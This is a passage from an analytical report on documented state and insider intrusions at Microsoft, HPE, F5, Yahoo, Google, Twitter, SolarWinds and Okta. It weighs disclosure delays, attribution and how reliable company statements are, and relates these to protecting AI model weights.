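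The intrusion continued because the stolen emails contained secrets that gave access to other systems. On March 8, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had used information from the emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft and its customers had shared some of these secrets by email, so Microsoft was warning those customers. The group had also increased some parts of its attack, such as password spraying, by as much as tenfold from January to February. In an amended filing, Microsoft warned investors that further unauthorized access might occur.

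The January and March statements can both be true. The group may have reached the source code only after January 19, or earlier without Microsoft noticing. Microsoft did not give the date. *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the company also refused to say what code the group had seen. Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of hiding the whole truth with misleading statements. That seems too strong for the January notice, which Microsoft had described as preliminary, but customers did learn much less in January than they needed to know.

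In its January notice, Microsoft specifically included AI systems in its reassurance. In its March notice, it said only that it had found no evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems," and did not mention AI systems. This is not evidence that Midnight Blizzard reached them, but Microsoft had last given an assurance about AI systems before it told the public about the source code.

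Neither of Microsoft's notices had mentioned federal agencies, but on April 11 CISA (2024) issued an emergency directive because the group had taken correspondence between agencies and Microsoft. CISA called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies" and required them to analyze the stolen emails and reset any compromised credentials.

Microsoft identified the intruders through its own investigation as Midnight Blizzard, a group the US and UK governments have identified as the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attribution to the SVR depends on both identifications, and both are well supported. Microsoft had tracked the group for years, including through the SolarWinds attack, and CISA also called the intruders Russian state-sponsored in its directive.

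Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and cloud services, announced an intrusion by the same group five days after Microsoft announced its own. HPE did not explain how the group got in. According to the filing in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), the group had been taking data from a small percentage of mailboxes since May 2023. HPE did not learn of this until someone notified it on December 12, about seven months later. Bajak reported that HPE would not say who had notified it.

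HPE had also received an earlier warning. In the same filing, it said it had learned in June 2023 that the group had taken a limited number of files, beginning in May. HPE had investigated, taken steps to contain the activity, and concluded that the incident was not material. It now thought the two incidents were probably related. If so, the intruders remained in its email for another six months after HPE believed it had dealt with them.

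Microsoft and HPE faced the same attacker at about the same time. Microsoft, which sells security products and studies this group, found the intrusion in under two months, while HPE learned of its own from someone else. An AI developer that can't recognize a particular intelligence service's habits may be closer to HPE's position.

By February 2025, HPE had begun notifying people whose personal information was in the stolen data (Paganini, 2025, *HPE is notifying individuals affected by a December 2023 attack*). HPE's *Notice of Data Event* to Maryland's attorney general covered 33 residents of the state.

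### F5 and its unpatched flaws

Anyone who controls a BIG-IP device, F5's main product, can watch or alter the traffic that passes through it. F5 has not publicly explained how intruders got into its network. Bloomberg, citing people F5 had briefed, reported in a story carried by Claims Journal (2025) that the intruders entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet. Bloomberg also reported that F5 had told customers its staff hadn't followed the security guidelines the company gives customers.

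If the reported date is right, the intruders were inside F5 for at least nineteen months before the company learned of them on August 9, 2025. One of Bloomberg's sources said they were almost inactive for more than a year of that time. Companies often delete logs after about a year because they are expensive to keep, so if intruders wait long enough, the logs showing how they got in can be deleted before anyone detects them.

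F5 announced the intrusion on October 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing that described "long-term, persistent access" without saying how long it lasted. The affected systems included a store of engineering knowledge and the system where F5 develops BIG-IP. The intruders copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix. Some of the copied files also showed how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

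The list of unpatched flaws may have been more useful to the intruders than the source code. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks told The Hacker News (2025) that finding exploitable flaws in stolen code normally takes time, but that these thieves had also taken details of flaws with no public fix. F5 announced 45 vulnerabilities that quarter, up from six the quarter before, which suggested to Sikorski that it was fixing the stolen ones as fast as it could. F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or let an attacker run code remotely, and of no attacks that used any undisclosed flaw.

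This puts F5 near the top of the middle depth. The intruders had long-term access to the systems where F5 built its main product. The equivalent at an AI developer would be the systems where researchers write training code and test new models. Those researchers often need access to model weights.

It is unclear who noticed the intruders, because F5 wrote only that it "learned" of them. CyberInsider (2025) reported that F5's own teams had spotted suspicious activity, but the article is weak evidence because it also dates the start of the intrusion to August 2025, which is incompatible with long-term access. An outside warning, like the one HPE received, would also fit F5's wording.

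F5 told the public about the intrusion 67 days after learning of it. About halfway through that period, on September 12, the US Department of Justice decided that a delay was warranted. F5 needed time to prepare updates, and an earlier announcement could have encouraged the intruders to use flaws in its products before customers had any defense. But the delay also left customers unaware for two months that a foreign state might have details of how their systems worked. On the day of the announcement, CISA issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to install the updates, most of them within a week. CISA judged that the stolen material gave the intruders a technical advantage in attacking F5's products.

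A week later, F5's security chief, Christopher Burger, admitted in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls "were uneven—strong in some places and not in others." Asked in the post why F5 hadn't disclosed the incident sooner, Burger answered that the company had tried to be timely and accurate and had worked closely with law enforcement. That doesn't explain the first month of the delay.

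F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" but did not name a country. CISA agreed that the intruders had ties to a state. Bloomberg's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cited unnamed people who blamed China. Reuters could not immediately verify the accusation, according to TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* (2025), and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it groundless.

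Some technical evidence supports the accusation. A longer version of Bloomberg's report, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025), described a guide F5 had sent customers for finding malware called Brickstorm. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant associates Brickstorm with a suspected Chinese espionage group that steals source code from technology companies and searches it for ways to attack their customers. That matches what happened at F5. But F5 said that CrowdStrike, a security company it had hired, wrote the guide and that the guide wasn't specific to F5, so the guide by itself doesn't prove what the intruders used. State involvement is well supported, and Chinese involvement is likely but less certain.

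Later sources add little about the intrusion itself. F5's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists $3 million in incident costs for the financial year that ended seven weeks after the discovery. F5's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual filing from November 2025, mentions a small number of inquiries from government authorities. *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers were exploiting a new critical flaw in BIG-IP, with more than 15,000 installations potentially at risk. Attackers often find flaws in this kind of product without stolen code, so the new attacks are only weak evidence that anyone has used what the intruders took from F5.

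### How far to trust a company's statement

A company's admission that intruders got in and took something valuable is usually reliable, because companies have strong reasons not to invent such things. F5's shares fell by more than 10 percent the day after its announcement, and shareholders sued, according to Glancy Law's *F5, Inc*.

Companies have more reason to exaggerate the attacker's skill, since being breached by a skilled foreign spy agency is less embarrassing than being breached by an ordinary criminal. Google, Adobe and F5 called the attacks on them sophisticated. Yet Microsoft lost its executives' email after someone guessed a password, and F5 reportedly left its own product unpatched. These attackers were certainly capable, and good intelligence services use easy ways in when they find them. But when a company calls its attacker "sophisticated", that is poor evidence that only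 a state could have succeeded. It's safer to count a case as a state intrusion when a government or an independent investigator agrees, as CISA did for Microsoft and F5.

Statements about what intruders did not reach need the most care. Companies typically write that they have "no evidence" of further access, which they can honestly say whether or not their logs would have shown it. The value of the statement depends on how likely they would be to find evidence if the access had happened. Suppose investigators initially estimate a 30 percent chance that intruders reached some further system, such as the storage for model weights. If the logs would show such access 90 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the estimate to about 4 percent. If the logs would show it only 20 percent of the time, finding nothing reduces the estimate only to about 26 percent.

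F5 may be closer to the second situation for the early part of its intrusion. Burger based some of the company's findings on "available logs," and the intruders had reportedly stayed quiet for longer than many companies keep logs. F5's claim that nobody had altered its source code is stronger, because an alteration would still be there to find, and F5 hired two outside firms, NCC Group and IOActive, to look for one. Likewise, an AI developer with a trustworthy record of its original weights could check today whether somebody had tampered with them, but it would need good logs to find out whether somebody had copied them last year.

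The first announcements also tended to understate how far the intruders had got. Later accounts added that they had reached a login system at Google, a store of seeds at RSA and source code at Microsoft. None of the three companies turned out to have overstated the intruders' reach. Three cases are too few to estimate how much first announcements understate it, and journalists are more likely to pursue a breach that looks worse than the official story. Still, it is better to treat the reach described in a first announcement as a minimum.

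When a company announces an attack depends partly on the law. RSA is missing from this comparison because it did not publish the date it discovered the attack.

| Company | Learned of the intrusion | Told the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mid-December 2009 | January 12, 2010 | About 4 weeks |
| Adobe | January 2, 2010 | January 12, 2010 | 10 days |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | December 12, 2023 | January 24, 2024 | 43 days |
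| Microsoft | January 12, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | 7 days |
| F5 | August 9, 2025 | October 15, 2025 | 67 days |

When Google and Adobe made their announcements, US securities law set no specific deadline for disclosing a cyberattack. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report a material incident (roughly, one important to a reasonable investor) within four business days. The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the intrusion, though it must decide without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can postpone a report that would endanger national security or public safety. F5 could therefore take 67 days and still describe its filing as timely. The Justice Department's decision to allow a delay can account for the second half of the wait, but F5 did not say when it had decided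 that the incident was material.

The rule has probably made more intrusions public, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. Microsoft reported its intrusion under the heading for material incidents while telling investors that it had not yet found any material effect on its finances. Another company with the same facts might have decided that a few stolen emails were immaterial and said nothing. HPE did roughly that in June 2023, before the rule took effect. Any count of public cases will also miss some of the most recent intrusions, because the victims haven't found them, are still deciding whether they are material, or have permission to delay disclosure.

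These duties fit AI developers poorly. The securities rule applies only to companies with reporting obligations to investors, which many private companies don't have. State laws on personal data also cover private companies, and they are why HPE was still writing to Maryland more than a year after it discovered the theft. But these laws protect people whose information has been stolen, and a file of model weights might not count as personal information.

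## Intrusions revealed by prosecutions and leaked documents

Prosecutors, leakers and former employees have revealed important facts about intrusions at Yahoo, Google, Twitter and Microsoft that the companies had not disclosed. A count based only on company statements would have missed some of these cases and almost entirely missed two kinds of intruder, Western intelligence agencies and the companies' own employees.

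### Yahoo's user database and the forged cookies

In September 2016 Yahoo announced that a state-sponsored intruder had stolen information about at least 500 million accounts in late 2014, but did not name the state. In March 2017 the US Justice Department charged three Russians and a Canadian-Kazakh national over the theft, as Hackett reported in *Yahoo Hack* (2017).

Two of the Russians, Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior Igor Sushchin, were officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. According to KQED's *U.S. Indicts 2 Russian Security Officials Over Yahoo Hack*, prosecutors said the officers hired two criminal hackers, Alexsey Belan and Karim Baratov. The officers' unit was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow on cybercrime. eWeek reported that the indictment alleged the officers gave Belan law enforcement and intelligence information to help him avoid detection.

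Belan copied part of Yahoo's user database and got into the tool that staff used to manage accounts. The database held the secret values Yahoo used to make login cookies, small files that keep a user logged in, much as Microsoft's login tokens do. The group could therefore look up a person of interest, forge a cookie for that account, and open the mailbox without a password. It did this to at least 6,500 accounts, according to SecurityWeek, or about one in 77,000 of those in the stolen data. Like Storm-0558, the group opened very few of the mailboxes it could reach. The Yahoo intrusion ranks at the greatest depth of access because the user database was among the company's most closely guarded assets.

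In April 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that Yahoo's security team had learned of the theft within days, in December 2014, and had attributed it to Russian hackers. Yahoo consulted law enforcement and warned 26 targeted users at the time, but did not tell the public for almost two years. Its successor company paid $35 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the indictment, the group targeted Yahoo from January 2014 or earlier until December 2016, so the attack apparently continued for some months after Yahoo disclosed the theft.

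Only Baratov has faced a US court. He pleaded guilty in November 2017 and received a five-year sentence. His job was mainly to break into accounts at other email providers, so his plea supports the claim that FSB officers hired hackers but provides little evidence of what Belan did inside Yahoo. Russia had arrested Dokuchaev and charged him with treason before the US charges became public, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Indicts Two Russian FSB Officers In Yahoo Hack* reports.

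There is enough evidence to count the Yahoo breach as a state intrusion, even though no court has tried the officers. The alleged targets included Russian journalists and US officials, who would interest an intelligence service more than a thief, and Yahoo and the US government both said a state was responsible. The officers might have been working partly for themselves, and Belan seems to have been, since prosecutors said he also used the stolen data to make money.

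Yahoo also disclosed in December 2016 that a separate theft in 2013 had affected a billion accounts, a figure it later raised to all three billion. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, so this report does not count the theft as a state intrusion.

### The tapped links between data centers

*NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had secretly tapped the cables linking Google's data centers to one another, and those linking Yahoo's. The Washington Post report drew on interviews with officials and documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The NSA ran the program, called MUSCULAR, with its British counterpart, GCHQ. DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) cited a document dated January 9, 2013, that gave a figure of about 181 million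 records, which the Post reported as the total for the previous 30 days.

Google kept copies of users' data in several data centers so that a failure in one would not destroy it. It encrypted the connection between a user's browser and its network but removed the encryption at the network's edge. The data then traveled between data centers in readable form, on the assumption that nobody else could access the cables. Two engineers with close ties to Google swore when reporters showed them an NSA slide with a sketch of the point where the public internet met Google's internal network.

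The NSA did this even though it could already get data from both companies through a court-approved program (Los Angeles Times, *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo*, 2013). So an AI developer can't assume that its own government will use only the legal route.

Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged" at the interception, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). Google had already begun to encrypt the links between its data centers, and in March 2014 it said it was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between them. Yahoo promised the same in November 2013 and finished by the end of March 2014. Microsoft announced similar plans in December 2013. The remedy was well known, so the companies could act this quickly once they thought it urgent.

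Leaked documents from the intruder are unusually good evidence of who was responsible, since nobody has to infer it from malware or servers, but they are poor evidence of most other things. The published documents did not establish when the tapping began or everything it collected, and neither Google nor Yahoo could supply the missing details. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, responded that the agency had no access to the companies' servers. That may well have been true, but it does not rule out a tap on the cables between the servers.

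The case fits badly into the three depths of access because the agencies read users' private data on a huge scale, but there is no sign that they took over a staff account or entered an internal system. It still meets the definition of a state intrusion because the agencies accessed two companies' private networks without authorization, though a narrower definition that counts only break-ins to computers would exclude it.

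A tap on a cable also affects the detection share, because it leaves nothing in the victim's logs. Before Snowden's leaks, even a perfect search of Google's records would probably have found no intrusion. An AI developer is exposed in the same way if it copies model weights between data centers over unencrypted links. With sound encryption, someone tapping the cable would also need the keys.

How cases come to light affects which countries appear in the record. US prosecutors charge Russian, Chinese and Saudi agents, but they have little reason to charge NSA staff for authorized operations. American and British intrusions mostly become public through leaks, and leaks on Snowden's scale are very rare.

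### Saudi Arabia's agents at Twitter

Saudi Arabia recruited people who already worked at Twitter. In November 2019, US prosecutors charged two former employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a third man accused of being an intermediary, with acting as Saudi agents. Abouammo had managed relationships with media figures in the Middle East. He allegedly gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents in exchange for $300,000, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *June 11 Supreme Court Update*. Alzabarah, an engineer, allegedly looked up the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015. That data could include email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help a government identify an anonymous critic.

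Twitter does not seem to have discovered this on its own. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company about Alzabarah in late 2015. Twitter questioned him that December and put him on leave, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A few days later, Twitter warned some users that state-sponsored actors might have targeted their accounts, but did not say that the suspect was an employee.

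Alzabarah has never stood trial. In August 2022, a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of several other crimes, but acquitted him on some fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025).

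In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's convictions, for obstructing the FBI's investigation, as Raymond reported in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026). He had given FBI agents a false invoice to explain the money when they interviewed him at home in Seattle. The Court held that prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle rather than in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling was about where to hold the trial and does not weaken the evidence that he worked for Saudi Arabia.

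Among these prosecutions, the Twitter case has the best-proved link to a state, because a jury had to decide whether Abouammo was an agent of a foreign government and an appeals court reviewed the result. The employees had permission to use Twitter's internal tools for their jobs, but not to look up dissidents for a government, so their access was unauthorized. A tally of state intrusions can include the case if it records insiders separately. Defenses that keep outsiders off the network would not have stopped either man.

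### Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

Of these cases, Linwei Ding's is the closest to what AI developers fear. Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued until May 2, 2023. Within a month of the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the job offer or the company.

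The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, covering the design of Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a specialized network card. The list does not include model weights. Prosecutors said Ding had transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* mentions more than 2,000 pages containing AI trade secrets, which may be a subset of the 14,000.

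Google had many of the controls that security specialists recommend. It logged employees' file transfers, limited these secrets to staff whose work required them, and automatically restricted network access for employees traveling to China. Ding pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop and uploaded it as PDFs, which the indictment says helped him evade immediate detection.

Google noticed a different upload, which Ding made from China on December 2, 2023. When an investigator questioned him six days later, he said he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. According to the indictment, Google searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads 19 months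 after the first. Door-camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if Ding were in the office.

Google had the evidence in its logs throughout, unlike Microsoft after the theft of its signing key, but it had no reason to look at Ding until late 2023. Good records can therefore show what an insider took without preventing the theft. Ding's method would be impractical for files as large as model weights, but the design secrets he took are much smaller.

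In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors pointed to his application for a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, in which he said he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level." They also said he had intended to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

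According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria objected at a June hearing that Ding had finished the uploads by the spring of 2023, while the evidence about state-controlled entities came from September and October. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned to work with such entities from the start. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but the judge said they had not presented this to the jury as a separate theft.

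In August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government." On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

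The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related companies, and an investment program that had backed Zhisuan. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry denied that China's AI progress owed anything to stolen secrets.

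Ding's theft belongs in an estimate of how often insiders steal AI secrets, but not in a count of state intrusions, even if the espionage convictions are eventually restored. Prosecutors argued that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, not that he worked for it. A developer would have lost the same files whether they went to a ministry or a start-up, and a start-up's copy could later reach a ministry.

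### Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws

Microsoft keeps an internal database of flaws in its software, including serious ones it has not yet fixed. In October 2017 Joseph Menn reported for Reuters, citing five former employees, that hackers had broken into this database and that Microsoft had discovered the breach in early 2013. The flaws affected some of the world's most widely used software, including Windows. Intruders could use such a list just as they could use the one taken from F5 twelve years later.

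Microsoft had announced an intrusion in February 2013, shortly after Facebook and Apple reported similar ones. It said malicious software had infected a small number of its computers and it had no evidence that customer data was affected, but it did not mention the database. Menn's sources said Microsoft had compared the stolen flaws with later attacks on other organizations and found no evidence that the hackers had used them, though some of the former employees thought Microsoft had too little data to be sure. Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months, so the stolen information would have lost most of its value well before the public heard of it.

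A state probably wasn't responsible for the 2013 attacks on Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and Twitter, which researchers have linked to a group known as Wild Neutron, Morpho or Butterfly. The security company Symantec concluded in 2015 that the group was probably stealing corporate secrets for profit. Kaspersky, another security company, also thought the group's choice of targets was unusual for a state, though it was impressed by the group's skill. No government has publicly named a sponsor. The case therefore doesn't count as a state intrusion, but it is good evidence that a short, reassuring announcement can hide a very serious breach. If a group without a state's resources did this, a capable intelligence service could presumably have done it too.

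### How late the evidence arrives

These cases took between nine months and nearly five years to become public. The delays in the table run from the earliest known activity to the first public report of the main facts by any source.

| Company | Earliest known activity | Public learned | Who revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Early 2013 | October 2017 | Former employees, through Reuters | More than 4 years |
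| Google and Yahoo (data links) | January 2013 or earlier | October 2013 | Snowden, through The Washington Post | At least 9 months |
| Yahoo (user database) | January 2014 or earlier | September 2016 | Yahoo; prosecutors named the FSB in March 2017 | At least 2 years 8 months |
| Twitter | Late 2014 | October 2018 | The New York Times, then prosecutors | Nearly 4 years |
| Google (Ding) | May 2022 | March 2024 | Prosecutors | 1 year 10 months |

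The median delay is about two years and eight months. The typical delay for all hidden intrusions must be longer, because the table includes only those that have surfaced. An apparent drop in intrusions from 2024 onward would therefore be weak evidence that companies had become safer.

Several of these cases also became public through luck. Snowden chose to copy the NSA's documents, and five former Microsoft employees chose to talk to a reporter. The public similarly learned of a 2023 breach at OpenAI from a newspaper the following year. Prosecutions depend less on luck, but they require a named suspect and evidence that prosecutors are willing to show in court, and a trial usually requires an arrest. Abouammo and Ding both lived in the United States. Hackers working from Moscow or Beijing rarely stand trial, so insiders are probably overrepresented among the cases that courts have tested.

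## One attack, many victims: SolarWinds and Okta

Announcements, leaks and prosecutions mostly concern companies that intruders got into, and they rarely reveal how many similar companies kept the same intruders out. An attack through a shared supplier can reveal this, because the customers who received the compromised product provide a total against which to count the breaches. Their outcomes also show how far one attacker got against different defenses.

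Two attacks of this kind are well documented. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for monitoring computer networks. In 2023 intruders stole files from the customer support system of Okta, which runs login systems for other companies.

### How the SolarWinds backdoor spread

The intruders were inside SolarWinds by January 2019, according to the company's own investigation. SolarWinds never established how they got in, but thought they had probably used an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed a password, or tricked an employee. The intruders tampered with the build system, which turns source code into a finished program. They left Orion's source code alone, so anyone who checked it would have found nothing wrong. They tested the method with harmless code in October 2019, then put a backdoor into versions of Orion released between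 March and June 2020.

A build system is one of a software company's most closely guarded assets, because customers install whatever it produces. The intrusion into SolarWinds was therefore of the deepest kind, and it happened before any of its customers were breached.

Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the security company FireEye, described the backdoor at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). The backdoor did nothing for 11 days after installation, which made it harder to connect its first signals to the update. It also looked for nearly 50 security products and shut them down, then contacted the intruders, who decided whether to go further. Mandia compared this first stage to cracking open a window and the second to entering the house to rob it.

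SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. Up to 18,000 had downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't reach the intruders. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet address lookups that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor.

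The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims, according to *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021). BNN Bloomberg reported that this count includes victims the intruders reached by means other than the SolarWinds backdoor. Senators at the hearing cited a Wall Street Journal report that about 30 percent of the victims had no connection to SolarWinds. Mandia said the most common other route was trying passwords, often ones exposed in earlier breaches. Sella Nevo's figure of a little over 200 is about twice either count. By any of these counts, the intruders went further at only about 1 percent or less of the organizations that downloaded the backdoor.

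Senator Ron Wyden argued at the hearing that a basic precaution would have prevented much of the damage. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor there was useless. Wyden asked why other agencies hadn't done the same, or at least used firewalls to block unnecessary connections. Mandia replied that FireEye carried out more than 600 simulated attacks a year and that a firewall had never stopped one. Wyden was right about this backdoor, and SolarWinds confirmed that Orion could work without internet access. But the precaution would not have protected the victims whom the same intruders reached through passwords.

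The attribution to Russia is strong. The US government blamed the SVR, the agency behind Midnight Blizzard's later theft of Microsoft's email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that the company had substantial evidence pointing to the SVR and none pointing elsewhere. Mandia said the evidence was most consistent with Russian espionage. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike, which investigated the breach for SolarWinds, was more cautious, saying his company could not confirm that the intruders were Russian but had no information to suggest otherwise.

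### What the intruders reached at Microsoft, FireEye, Cisco and Intel

At FireEye the intruders stole login credentials, then used them to read emails and documents. They were particularly interested in employees who worked with the government. They also took some of FireEye's "red team" tools, which imitate real attackers to test customers' security. FireEye's CEO told the House that none of the tools exploited unknown flaws (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). FireEye published more than 500 countermeasures so that other companies could detect or block the tools.

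The intruders got into Microsoft's source code. Microsoft (2021) found that they first opened a file in late November 2020 and lost access after the company noticed unusual activity in December. They viewed only a few files in most of the repositories they entered, but they downloaded code from a small number. The downloaded code included parts of the Azure cloud service's security and login systems and parts of the Exchange email software. Their search terms suggested that they were looking for passwords and keys. Microsoft found no working credentials for its live systems in the code, and no evidence that the intruders had reached those systems or customer data.

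Smith told the senators that the theft did not threaten security because Microsoft's defenses assume that outsiders will sometimes see its code. Every employee could already read it. This approach is reasonable for source code, but model weights are valuable partly because other people don't have them, so a developer could not give every employee a copy and remain secure.

Cisco and Intel reported much less. Cisco did not use Orion to manage its own network and found the backdoor only in labs and on a limited number of employees' computers, according to Computing's *Cisco acknowledges some of its systems compromised by SolarWinds malware*. Bloomberg's source said nearly two dozen lab machines were infected. Intel, Nvidia and VMware had also received the update, SearchSecurity reported, and all four companies said they had no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor. These were early statements,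 and Intel and Nvidia were still investigating when they made them, according to CRN's *Intel, Nvidia Swept Up In SolarWinds Attack*.

The same backdoor led to the theft of tools at FireEye and apparently to nothing at Intel, but this doesn't show that Intel had better defenses. The intruders may have looked at the list of infected companies and decided that Intel wasn't worth the effort, or that a Cisco lab was a poor place to start. Microsoft's final account doesn't explain how the intruders got the accounts they used, so comparing Microsoft with the other companies is less exact than it looks.

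### How FireEye noticed

In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff received an alert that an employee had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but the staff checked and learned that the employee had not registered the phone. As at the State Department in 2023, discovering the intrusion depended on staff following up an ambiguous alert.

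FireEye then assigned more than 100 people to find out how the intruders got in. After running out of other leads, they turned to an Orion server, which held the earliest trace of the intrusion. The update contained 18,000 files, and they had to take its programs apart to find the backdoor. FireEye announced its own breach on December 8, told SolarWinds about the backdoor on December 12, and warned the public the next day. Few companies could have done this, but investigating breaches is FireEye's business.

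Even so, the intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. Mandia said they might be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week. In his House statement, he said the other victims had no idea intruders had got in until law enforcement or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

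The public might therefore have learned of the campaign much later, or never, if FireEye had ignored one alert. Mandia thought somebody would have uncovered it eventually, since government officials had already noticed odd behavior on some networks. FireEye also chose to disclose the breach, though its lawyers had advised that it had no legal duty to do so at that point.

Many victims have never identified themselves. Senator Mark Warner warned soon after the discovery that several high-profile ones remained unknown, according to The Record's *Sen. Warner Says U.S. ‘Underestimate[s] and Underreport[s]’ on Russian Hacks*. The SEC, the US securities regulator, later wrote to companies it believed the attack might have affected, asking for information. If a hundred companies really were victims, most are missing from any list based on public statements, even though this is one of the most heavily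 investigated intrusions in history.

### Okta's support files

When a customer reports a problem, Okta's support staff may ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a web browser and a site. The recording can include a session token, the kind of login token that Storm-0558 had to forge. A thief who finds a real token in the file can use it to get into the account without the password or any second login step.

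The intruders got into the support system with the password of a service account, which is used by software rather than a person. Bradbury (2023), Okta's security chief, wrote in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and the browser had saved the password to that profile. He thought the intruders had most likely obtained it by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

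Between September 28 and October 17, 2023, the intruders opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers. They used tokens from these files to take over sessions at five of those customers.

Okta's customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta suspected that 1Password had a malware or phishing problem. BeyondTrust, a security company, reported an attack on October 2, and a third customer reported one on October 12. Okta's investigators were looking for log entries created when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruders had gone straight to the list of files, which created a different kind of entry, so Okta missed the downloads for 14 days. It found them only after BeyondTrust supplied an IP address that the intruders had used.

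Okta shut the intruders out on October 17 and canceled the tokens in the files it knew they had taken, but its log was missing the last few hours of their access. That gap is probably why a stolen token still worked on October 18, when someone used it to get into Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites. Okta found the remaining stolen files on October 19 and canceled the tokens in them too.

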